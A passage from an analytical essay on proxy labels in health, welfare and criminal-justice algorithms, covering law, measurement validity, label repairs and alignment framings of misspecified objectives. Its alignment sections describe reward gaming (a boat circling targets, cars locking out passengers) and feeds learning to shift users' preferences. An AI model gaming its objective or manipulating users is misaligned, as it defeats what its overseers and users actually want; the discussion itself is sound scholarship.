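The federal government has since largely abandoned this approach. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies not to enforce disparate impact rules (The Jerusalem Post, *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*). The Transportation Department rescinded part of its rules in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*). According to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department followed in July and now counts a policy's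 unequal effects as discrimination only if they are intentional. HHS also dropped the standard in a 2026 final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses what this could mean for racial disparities in health.

Agencies were the main enforcers of these rules because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Patients can still sue over intentional discrimination, but intent would be very hard to prove against developers who left race out of the model and chose spending as the label because it was convenient. In employment law, by contrast, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so agencies cannot repeal it.

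Since July 2024, a separate federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has banned health-care organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through medical decision tools. The HHS Office for Civil Rights wrote that the rule covers tools for managing whole groups of patients, and cited the 2019 audit in its explanation. Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

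The duty to look for risky tools thus depends on a tool's inputs, not its label. It would probably cover a spending model that uses age and sex, but a hospital checking a list of inputs would have no particular reason to ask what the model predicts. The duty would not cover a model with none of the listed inputs, although the general ban would still apply.

In 2025 the American College of Radiology said it was unclear how HHS would enforce the rule. In June 2026 HHS announced that a court had struck down the parts on gender identity, and that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS has dropped disparate impact under Title VI. The rule may therefore offer little protection against a label that harms Black patients unintentionally.

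States can go further, as New York did in July 2024 when it told insurers to test AI systems for bias and, if they found a disproportionate effect on a group, to look for a less biased alternative. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers are also responsible for tools they buy from others. The guidance applies to pricing and the decision to offer cover, but not to the choice of patients for extra care.

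European law does not require proof of intent. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and social security. It bans neutral rules that put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the rules are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, the characteristic Amsterdam tried to correct for.

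The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to register them, examine their training data for bias, and state what they assume the data measure. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or health services. The last duty comes closest to a legal check on proxy labels, because a developer who used spending to represent need would have to say so. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these public-authority systems.

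### Who bears the harm

Rambachan and colleagues offer two explanations for why the algorithm predicted spending. In the first, health is hard to reduce to one number, and the developers chose spending for convenience. In the second, spending was the right target for hospitals and insurers that wanted to maximise profit, but the wrong one for society. If the second is correct, the bills were accurate and the model did what its buyers wanted. A reviewer who judged it by the buyers' purpose would find no fault, even though sick patients were losing places. Under the bias reading, a reviewer would start with those patients and check whether they fared as well as others with the same need. Comparing groups can also reveal harm that averages hide, such as the offsetting errors that Modenesi and colleagues found.

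Benjamin would have researchers measure how institutions create risk as well as compare patients. For patient B, who has no car and loses pay for every appointment, that might mean recording which clinics lose patients because of distance or opening hours. A hospital could then change the clinics as well as the score.

The bias reading is less useful when a label works poorly for every group. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, yet a comparison of Black and White patients could have found no gap. The result of an audit also depends on which groups the auditors choose to compare. Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality alone. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap.

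## The reading as data error and the repairs it recommends

Amsterdam adjusted its welfare model to spread wrongful flags evenly across groups, but it had only its own staff's judgement of which flags were wrong. On the data-error reading, a developer should check the label before comparing groups, because a bad label can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. But "data error" covers several faults that need different repairs.

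| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty reading of the right quantity | Oximeters that overstate blood oxygen in people with darker skin | A better instrument, or a correction based on blood tests |
| An incomplete record | Diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed | Tests for people whom doctors have not tested |
| An accurate record of the wrong quantity | Spending in place of medical need | A different label |

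### Faulty readings and missing cases

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the reading too high. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The oximeter estimates the quantity doctors want to know, and they can use the blood test to measure and correct its error.

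Software can also measure a quantity wrongly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a fault that Human Rights Watch found in the UK's Universal Credit system. The system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period that began when they applied. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system then treated a monthly income of £1,000 as £2,000 and cut the person's benefit. The developers could have caught this by moving the start date and checking whether the income figure changed, which requires no independent record of anyone's true income.

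Incomplete records are harder to detect, because a missing diagnosis looks the same as good health. Leaving false diagnoses aside,

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeing a doctor, given a stroke) × P(diagnosis, given both)

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used hospital records to find which facts about patients predicted a stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke, which makes medical sense, but also accidental injuries, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. Cancer screening probably doesn't cause strokes, but people who go for screening see doctors often, so a doctor is more likely to notice and record a stroke if they have one. The model had partly learned to predict who seeks care. A hospital that used it to prevent strokes would direct its efforts towards people who already get plenty of medical attention.

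The 2017 study could not count the strokes that doctors had missed. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, came closer to counting them by using later evidence, which can reveal a stroke that doctors failed to diagnose at the time. In Florida, emergency doctors were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. A model trained only on the original diagnoses would therefore tend to underestimate Black patients' risk of stroke, even though nobody had entered a false result.

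### Why accurate bills can still mismeasure need

Inaccurate or missing records don't explain the failure of the hospital's spending algorithm. Insurers record what they pay with great care. A team that corrected every mistyped or missing bill would still have found that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, because hospitals and doctors gave Black patients less care. If "data error" means only that a record is false or incomplete, the label had no significant error, and Optum's reply that the model predicted cost well is a full answer.

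Jacobs and Wallach offer a wider definition of measurement error, which does fit the case. They start from a *construct*, an idea such as need or teaching ability that nobody can observe directly. To measure it, a developer has to link it to something observable. For the spending algorithm there were two links:

recorded spending = actual spending + recording error

actual spending = medical need

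The first equation was nearly correct with the error set to zero. The second was wrong because spending also depends on access to care and on how the health system treats the patient. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes proxies as a special case of such measurement models. Its example is an employer who measures employee quality by average salary over the past three years. Even with exact payroll records, this measure can undervalue good workers whom earlier employers underpaid.

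Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity, or how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure, into seven aspects. The table applies them to spending, using the results of the 2019 audit.

| Aspect | Question | Spending as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since very ill patients usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover what matters and nothing else? | No, since bills also reflect access to care |
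| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures? | Partly, since sicker patients cost more within each racial group |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something it should not? | Yes, differences in access and treatment that go with race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts? | Unequally, since Black patients were sicker at the same score |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it reproduce known findings? | Poorly, since it hides most of the health gap between Black and White patients |
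| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Some of the sickest patients miss out on extra care |

Spending passes the most superficial check and does badly on most of the others. But auditors can misapply these checks. Jacobs and Wallach cite the low Black share of selected patients as a sign of poor discriminant validity. That share was higher than the Black share of all patients, so it is weak evidence on its own. The strong evidence comes from comparing patients with the same score. Convergent validity can also mislead auditors if the other measure has the same flaw. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that predicts arrests.

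Researchers still use the framework. Coston's 2026 test is a statistical procedure for checking one aspect of it, discriminant validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the whole framework to language models that judge other models' answers.

The data-error reading remains possible under the wider definition, but the error is now in inferring need from a bill rather than in the database. A data-cleaning team can correct an oximeter reading or a misdated wage without asking what the hospital is trying to achieve, but someone has to answer that question before spending can be replaced as the label.

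### Outcomes under conditions that nobody observed

Even an accurate record of the right quantity can mislead. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that better labels can never fully solve this problem, because records describe what happened under the care each patient received, while decisions usually depend on what would happen under different care.

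Tal's main example dates from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was on a team that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors hoped to use the predictions to decide whom to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network was fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.86. But another model, a set of readable rules trained on the same data, included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely reason, doctors said, was that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

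Suppose pneumonia kills 15% of patients with asthma under ordinary care but only 5% in intensive care, and 10% of other patients under ordinary care. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and the others receive ordinary care, the records correctly show death rates of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. A hospital that used these rates to send "low-risk" patients home would start with those who have asthma, withdrawing the care that had ktheir death rate low. More records from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because its doctors would keep treating patients with asthma differently.

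Tal calls this *target specification bias* and distinguishes it from proxy errors in which the label and the goal are different sorts of thing, such as cost and illness. Here the label and the goal were both deaths from pneumonia. A label based on chronic conditions has a similar weakness. A patient whose doctor keeps their diabetes under control may have fewer flare-ups than an equally ill patient without a doctor, and a model could rate the first patient as needing less help.

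Tal recommends borrowing from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second assumes an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can achieve. Physicists therefore vary the conditions in their atomic clocks, estimate what the frequency would be without disturbance and report how uncertain that estimate is. Developers of medical models could likewise estimate how far their labels are from the outcomes that doctors care about, and add a margin of error. But physicists have precise, well-tested theories of how a clock responds to disturbance. Nobody has such a theory of how care changes patients' outcomes, so a realistic margin of error would often be wide.

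Tal's argument is strongest for records of ordinary care, because a randomised trial can show the average effect of different care. But random assignment is not always acceptable. To learn the true risk that pneumonia poses to people with asthma, doctors would have to withhold intensive care from patients who need it.

### Collecting the true outcome for a sample

The most direct repair for a bad label is to measure the true goal, but doing this for everyone is often too expensive. Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, notes that a hospital can learn about unrecorded illness by surveying patients or having staff read doctors' notes, but only for a small group. A model trained on that group alone would avoid the bias of one trained on the large proxy dataset, but it would be less precise.

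Bastani combines the two. In the simplest version, each outcome is a weighted sum of a person's features. The developer first fits the weights b₁, b₂, … to the proxy data, and then uses the small sample to find corrected weights w₁, w₂, … that minimise

average (true outcome − prediction)² + λ × (|w₁ − b₁| + |w₂ − b₂| + …)

The second term penalises every departure from the proxy model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A weight therefore keeps its value from the proxy model unless changing it improves the fit to the true outcomes by enough to outweigh the penalty.

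The method works well if the proxy is wrong about only a few features. On the travel site Expedia, Bastani found that a high price discouraged people from booking a hotel much more than from clicking on one, while the other features had similar effects on both. A small sample of bookings is enough to correct the weight on price. In such cases, the method needs exponentially less true-outcome data, in terms of the number of features, than common ways of combining the two datasets.

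The assumption that the error involves only a few features is less plausible for the spending algorithm. Poor access to care affects spending on many illnesses and treatments, so the error probably involves many features. A developer could check this with a large sample of true outcomes, but a developer with such a sample would not need the method.

The sample must also represent the people whom the model will score. Hospitals have test results only for patients who were tested, and doctors order tests for those they suspect of being ill. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with an algorithm's predictions of the test results. Untested patients had no results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them over the next 30 days. Many whom the algorithm had rated high-risk suffered serious harm or died.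 This is good evidence that doctors had missed some heart attacks, though a later death is itself a proxy, since it may have another cause.

The UK benefits department avoids the selection problem by sending caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests, but the caseworkers' decisions are still only judgements about fraud. For crime, there may be no way to collect the true outcome. A court could survey a random sample of defendants about their offences, but it would have to trust their answers.

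### Modelling how the label arises

Developers who cannot collect the true outcome can try to describe how it turns into the label, then use that description to infer the outcome from the label. Guerdan and colleagues provide a diagram in which developers state their assumptions about how the model's features, information that only staff have, the decision, the true outcome and the proxy affect one another. The decision may affect both the outcome and the proxy, and not necessarily in the same direction. For instance, enrolling a patient in a care programme can improve their health while raising their medical costs, so a model that treats higher costs as a sign of greater need will get the programme's effect backwards.

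The diagram shows what a developer must assume but gives no numbers. Mikhaeil and colleagues add them with a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior estimates from other sources. They tested it on diabetes in a US health survey, where the label was whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person. The survey had also measured blood sugar, so the researchers could hide each person's true diabetes status from the model and check its predictions against it.

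Their model gives each person an unobserved level of severity, which depends on the features:

diabetes if severity ≥ 0

diagnosis if severity ≥ t + e

Here t is the extra severity a person needs before a doctor diagnoses them, and e is a small personal variation, such as reluctance to see doctors. In the model, t is higher for people without health insurance, and doctors never diagnose diabetes in people who do not have it.

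Nobody can learn t from diagnoses alone, so the researchers took it from a published estimate that 29% of uninsured people with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured people. At those rates, a true risk of 10% would appear in the diagnoses as 7.1% for uninsured people and 8.4% for insured people. A clinic that screened everyone with a predicted risk above 8% would include these insured people but miss uninsured people with the same true risk. With the correction, predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. Two ordinary models, one with insurance status and one without, both underestimated the risk.

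The demonstration is convincing for a disease that a blood test can detect. The conditions were favourable, however, because the published estimate came from the same series of national surveys as the data. A hospital whose patients differ from the national average would need its own estimate of t.

The equivalent numbers do not exist for crime. A rearrest rate of 10% is equally consistent with 20% of defendants reoffending and the police catching half of them, or 40% reoffending and the police catching a quarter. Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated their policing data, so they knew the correct values and could centre the model's prior estimates on them. When they used wrong values instead, the predictions became less accurate. If the error concerned how neighbourhood affects offending, the predictions also became biased by neighbourhood.

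The researchers accept that assumptions about true crime rates cannot be tested, so they recommend varying the assumptions and reporting how much the predictions change. If a defendant looks dangerous under one plausible assumption and safe under another, the court at least learns that the score cannot determine which is true. An ordinary rearrest score is just as uncertain, but the court cannot see it. The correction also has to use whatever characteristic the label error depends on. If that is race, the correction may break US rules on equal treatment.

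### Combining several labels

A single proxy usually leaves something out, so a developer may combine several. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, measuring socioeconomic status by income alone would place a wealthy artist with few sales, or a student with rich parents, near the bottom of the scale. Adding wealth, education and occupation would correct much of that. A hospital could combine chronic conditions, blood tests, avoidable admissions and patients' own reports of pain. The manufacturer's index of predicted health and cost was a simple combination of this kind.

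Combining labels reduces error only if their errors differ in direction. Suppose a hospital has three measures of need on the same scale, and they understate group B's need by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 conditions. Their average understates it by 0.7, which is better than the worst measure but worse than the best. Bills, diagnoses and hospital visits all depend on access to a doctor, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction.

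Statistical methods that extract a common factor from several labels usually assume that the labels agree only because each reflects the true goal, such as medical need. If access to care influences all of them, the common factor will mix need with access, and no analysis of the labels alone will detect this. A label from a different source, such as a survey that reaches people who rarely see a doctor, is therefore more useful than several additional columns from the billing system.

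The developer must also choose the weights. If a hospital gives pain half the weight of a chronic condition, that choice affects who gets a place, and nobody can determine whether it is right by collecting more data on pain and illness.

### Giving up the prediction

If none of these repairs is good enough, an organisation can stop predicting. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that this should be the default for systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight consequential ones in detail, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Optum's Impact Pro.

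Wang and colleagues tested each system against seven objections, one of which is a mismatch between the recorded target and the intended construct. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. Social scientists also use imperfect proxies, but mostly to study whole populations, whereas these systems use them to make decisions about individuals. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

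The evidence is uneven because some of it comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers also chose the eight cases for their importance, so the cases are not a random sample. Their claim that technical changes cannot overcome these objections looks too strong when applied to the choice of label, given how much a new label improved the selection of patients in the hospital data. The new label was still imperfect, but the size of a mismatch matters as well as its existence.

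The alternatives Wang and colleagues suggest include simple eligibility rules and partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard. Both are easier to explain and challenge than a score. But a rule such as "at least three chronic conditions" still misses people whose conditions are undiagnosed. Rules can also be crude, or favour whichever groups lobby best. A lottery needs only a rough measure of need, but it treats the sickest eligible patient the same as the least sick.

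Using a lottery instead of prediction for a while may help with Tal's problem by supplying the missing data. Because chance decides who gets a place, the eligible patients who miss out form a fair comparison group, and the hospital can learn how much the programme helps. It could later use that knowledge to choose patients better.

### Who decides what counts as need

One objection to all of these repairs is that somebody has to define need before a hospital can measure it, and that definition is a value judgement. A doctor may define need by the severity of an illness, a patient by pain, and an insurer by the risk of an expensive admission.

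Jacobs and Wallach accept much of this. They distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea, which evidence can help resolve, from disputes about the idea itself, which they regard as being about values. They want people to argue about those values openly instead of hiding them in technical choices. Tal likewise notes that patients, doctors, managers and insurers may define the same target differently, and recommends consulting all of them.

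Measurement is still useful despite this objection, because a label can fail under every definition its users would seriously defend. In the 2019 audit, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, whether sickness was measured by diagnoses or by laboratory results. People who disagree about how to weigh these measures can still agree that the score understated Black patients' need.

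The definitions do not always agree, however. Jacobs and Wallach consider it enough for the designers of care programmes to state what they mean by patient benefit, which is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But that is a factual claim, and in the Waymark study the rankings by risk and by predicted benefit mostly favoured different patients. Better data can reveal such a conflict and show how many people it affects, but cannot settle whether a hospital should help the sickest patients or those who would gain most. If a hospital openly states that it aims to find the patients who will cost the most, spending is a valid measure of that aim, so on the data-error reading there is nothing to repair.

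## The reading as a misspecified objective and the repairs it recommends

The misspecification reading puts the fault in the choice of aim. A hospital that openly set out to find its most expensive patients would have no measurement error to correct, but it might still give places to the wrong people. Obermeyer said of the audit's finding that nothing had gone wrong inside the algorithm and that the problem was what people had told it to do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, describe many other failures in the same terms.

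### The argument and its supporters

For the spending score, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model predicted its label, future spending, accurately.
2. The label was not the goal, which was to find patients in medical need.
3. Predicting spending more accurately would not have brought the label any closer to the goal.
4. The fault therefore lies in what the developers fitted the model to do.

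UnitedHealth and its critics agree that the model predicted spending well, as the company said in a statement published by Government Technology. The derivation with a fixed gap between label and goal supports the claim about accuracy, because better predictions do not narrow the gap. The claim that medical need was the goal is more open to dispute, since hospitals, insurers and patients may want different things from a score.

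*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of fault. A designer may choose the wrong objective function, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. Or the objective may be right but the training data poor. Using spending as a label for health fits the first description. It also partly fits the second, because a hospital can test a patient's health but cannot afford to test everyone every year.

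The misspecified-objective argument does not apply to every failed proxy. CarCorp's models barely beat chance for people with credit scores near 500, so they predicted their own label poorly, whether or not it was the right label.

Rudner and Toner describe a system's objective at three levels. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want, the *design specification* is what they build into the system, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does in use. The table applies these levels to three cases.

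| System | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending score | Find the patients in greatest need | Predict next year's spending | Black patients at the cut-off are sicker than White patients |
| UK liver-allocation score | Gain years of life and prevent deaths on the list | Compare survival over five years | Patients who would soon die without a transplant rank highest |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Show posts that users value | Add up predicted likes, comments and shares | Hostile political posts rank higher |

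On this reading, the fault is that the system's design does not match the ideal. A system can also behave badly because it carries out its design poorly, as when a model predicts its label inaccurately, and a better label would not fix that.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the broadest version of this view in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They call fairness and bias problems in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems" and compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts are rarely complete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield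 argue that AI designers face similar limits, but that a machine lacks this shared background.

The comparison fits the way companies choose labels. CarCorp could have bought more credit data but judged it too expensive, and the liver score's developers had no survival records beyond five years. But the paper's definition of misalignment is very broad, covering any objective that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Nearly every label discussed so far would qualify. So would a faulty oximeter reading, even though the doctor in that case is trying to measure the right quantity.

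Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, make the narrower claim that the hospital audit is an example of "social value misalignment", their term for systems that conflict with values such as fairness. They describe the audited software as a diagnostic tool that performed poorly for some groups, which is not quite right, because it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. More usefully, they point out that researchers doing technical work on alignment mostly assume one person instructing one machine, whereas the patients whom the hospital algorithm ranked had no part in choosing its target.

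In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In his view, people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. His usual present-day example is a social media feed that maximises clicks. He thinks such a feed will not only show people what they already like to click on but also learn to change their preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. Whether it learns to change preferences depends on how the company trains it.

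### Whose objective was it?

The audited hospital had contracts that made it bear some of the cost of its patients' care. If an insurer pays a hospital $10,000 for a patient's care over a year and the care costs $14,000, the hospital loses some or all of the difference, so it has a financial reason to predict which patients will be expensive. If that was why the audited hospital bought the software, predicted spending may have been close to what it wanted.

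Whether the label was a mistake therefore depends on whose goal one compares it with.

| Whose goal | What they want to know | Is total spending the wrong target? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | Who is ill, or whom the programme would help | Yes |
| A hospital trying to improve health | The same | Yes |
| A hospital trying to cut its costs | Whose costs the programme could prevent | Yes, but it is closer |
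| An insurer setting premiums | What its customers will cost | No |

The third row is the least obvious. A nurse who phones a patient cannot prevent the cost of an operation the patient needs anyway. A hospital that cares only about money should therefore look for avoidable costs, and the model trained to predict those costs found more of them and selected more Black patients. Some of the harm to patients thus came from a label that was bad even for a hospital trying to cut costs, and the hospital could correct that part without giving up any money.

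The rest may be a conflict of interests. Even with a perfect forecast of savings, the hospital would pass over a patient whose illness is painful but cheap to treat, or one whose care would cost more if a nurse helped them get it. The hospital would get what it wanted, and the patient would go without help. Rambachan and colleagues offered this as the second explanation for the choice to predict spending, and it is hard to call it misspecification, because nobody chose the objective by mistake.

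Economists have long called part of this difficulty the principal–agent problem, in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield build on that literature and accept that any objective for a whole society will be misaligned with some members' values. Their framework can therefore describe the conflict, but only after someone has decided whose welfare counts.

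The repair depends on whether the label was a mistake or serves the organisation's interests. An organisation that learns of a mistake should want to correct it, so an audit may be enough. If the label serves the organisation's interests, someone has to change those interests, for example by paying hospitals for improvements in health, or a regulator has to overrule them. Events after 2019 are partly consistent with both explanations. The manufacturer helped to test a better index, but Optum was still selling forecasts of future cost years later, and some of its customers had good reasons to buy them. Milliman, which also sells risk scores, has acknowledged that developers design most such algorithms to predict cost rather than illness.

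The UK liver score is a clearer example of misspecification. NHS Blood and Transplant had no profit motive, and its stated aims included gaining more years of life from the available livers. The score conflicts with that aim because it ignores every year after the fifth. By contrast, a social media company that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer, so engagement may be a good proxy for what the company wants but a poor one for what users value.

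### Prediction and the search for loopholes

In one experiment, OpenAI rewarded an AI player for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the boat circled a group of targets that earned points and never finished. Alignment researchers call this *specification gaming*. As in the hospital case, the designers rewarded something other than what they wanted. But nobody intended the boat to circle the targets, while the spending model only estimated what patients would cost, as its developers intended.

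Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, explain the difference mathematically. When a system learns from data, training solves

choose h to minimise E[loss(x, y, h(x))], where (x, y) comes from D

Here x is a person's features, y the label, h the model and D the population that supplied the records. When a system learns from experience, by *reinforcement learning*, training solves

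choose π to maximise E[reward(s, a)], where (s, a) comes from P(π)

Here s is a sequence of situations, a is the system's actions, and π is its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. In the first problem, D does not depend on the model, so the only way to reduce the loss is to predict better. In the second, P depends on π, so the system can increase its reward by changing what happens in the world. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call harm that arises in this way *strategic* misalignment, and prove that learning from data does not produce it. Their proof amounts to observing that a model's predictions cannot alter the records it trains on.

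The paper classes other harms as *agnostic*. Its example is Netflix's recommendation system, which learned what viewers liked from past data. Binge-watching emerged only after Netflix deployed it, much as cars changed the climate without any engineer intending it. The paper calls such systems "safe" in the limited sense that their harms come from side effects or misuse, as the harms of any technology can.

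That label is misleading for the hospital. The racial gap was already present in the scores, and anyone with the blood tests could have calculated it before the hospital enrolled any patients. It was neither a remote consequence of releasing the software nor malicious use. The proof also assumes that the records come from a fixed population, and this assumption fails when predictions direct the patrols that produce the next arrest records.

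The distinction is still useful because it explains why a new label worked so well in the hospital data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for safety, comfort and driving at the legal speed. The cars earn all three rewards by locking their passengers out and driving smoothly along the motorway. A designer could add a reward for carrying passengers, but a strong enough optimiser might find another loophole. A model that predicts chronic conditions can predict them badly, or the records can be incomplete, but it cannot make patients look healthier to improve its score.

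Whether Russell's warning applies to a social media feed depends on how the company trains it. If the company trains a model to predict likes and comments from past behaviour, then adds up the predictions, the training does not reward the model for changing anyone's preferences. If the company instead used reinforcement learning to maximise each user's clicks over several months, changing the user would be one way to increase the reward, so the warning would apply. The three-month experiments around the 2020 election found no measurable change in polarisation, but they did not test a feed trained this way.

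People can also game a system, even if the system does not game its own objective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* attributes a feed's effects to the combination of its design and the behaviour of users and creators, who adapt to what spreads, as political parties did on Facebook. A company therefore could not predict the effect of a new objective from the formula alone.

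### Is misspecification an accident?

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designer had a different objective in mind. Critics object that this definition assumes good intentions and treats the designer's choices as technical errors.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare the definition with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The human operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of operators' behaviour but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A better objective for the car's software would not have fixed this lack of oversight.

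In another of their cases, medical guidelines and journal articles served as a proxy for patient records. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments, but privacy law kept the developers from using the records. The advice was often too general to help, and the system did not adapt when a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers. The centre closed the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. The developers had gone ahead even though they knew the difference between articles and patients.

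Raji and Dobbe also point out that people who control a system may knowingly choose objectives that harm others. Describing the result as a gap between the designer's intention and the system's behaviour leaves out the possibility that the intention itself was harmful.

Two papers develop this criticism. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare AI failures with disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle loss, where people inside the organisations had known of the danger beforehand. They treat the spending score as a case of poor risk perception, in which developers worried about bias but did not see that their own label concealed it. (The 2019 audit shows that the developers left out race, but contains little evidence of what worried them.) Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that such harms are unsurprising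 by-products of basic design choices, and that treating AI as something dangerous to be controlled helps the companies that build it avoid responsibility.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already stopped using the word "accident". They describe misspecification as routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, and list deliberate reasons for it, including a decision not to spend more on design. Their version of the reading can accommodate most of what the critics say about choices. They say less about power, because in their framework the designer and the machine are supposed to share the same goal.

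Calling the gap between a label and medical need "largely unavoidable" can also become an excuse. Some gap is unavoidable, but the one Obermeyer and colleagues found was much larger than it had to be, since the same insurance claims allowed them to predict avoidable costs instead. The critics are right that someone chose total spending when a better label was available, but they do not show that the label was unimportant. Kroll and colleagues warn that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system, which fits a hospital where enrolment also depended on doctors and clinics. Even so, changing the label alone made a large difference to which patients ranked highest.

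### Changing the objective

If the objective was misspecified, the most direct repair is to decide what the system is for and then look for a label that fits. The data scientists who spoke to Guerdan and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with the available data. Hospital staff might first agree that the programme exists to prevent crises, then ask whether bills, diagnoses or emergency visits record crises best. The relabelling experiments show how much changing the label can achieve, but the trials of care programmes show that "need" may still be the wrong target.

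When one label leaves out something important, a developer can add others, but must choose a weight for each. Social media companies were adding labels long before the recent audits. By 2015, Facebook was asking users for their opinions of particular posts and training models on the answers, so that it could rank lower the posts people would probably dislike even if they clicked on them.

A more ambitious repair, proposed by Russell, is to build a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their choices, requests and corrections. In the simplest mathematical version, called an assistance game, a person knows the goal and a robot must learn it while helping. Under certain assumptions, the robot never gains by preventing the person from switching it off, because the person's wish to switch it off is evidence that the robot is doing the wrong thing. Rudner and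 Toner describe a related method, *inverse reward design*, in which the system treats its stated objective as one piece of evidence about what the designers want.

A hospital could apply a modest form of the idea by ranking patients by predicted spending, chronic conditions and avoidable admissions, enrolling those who rank highly on all three, and asking doctors to review those whose ranks differ widely. A doctor would then at least review Patient B, who has four conditions but low bills. However, the method would miss people whose needs don't appear in any of the records. Rudner and Toner also caution that the existing methods are costly or hard to apply and offer no guarantee.

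### Putting the cost of errors into training

A label is only part of a model's objective. The loss function also determines how much each kind of mistake matters, and developers often adjust it to match their users' priorities. A doctor would rather order an unnecessary check than miss a case of pneumonia. If missing a case is 99 times as bad, it seems natural to penalise it 99 times as heavily in training.

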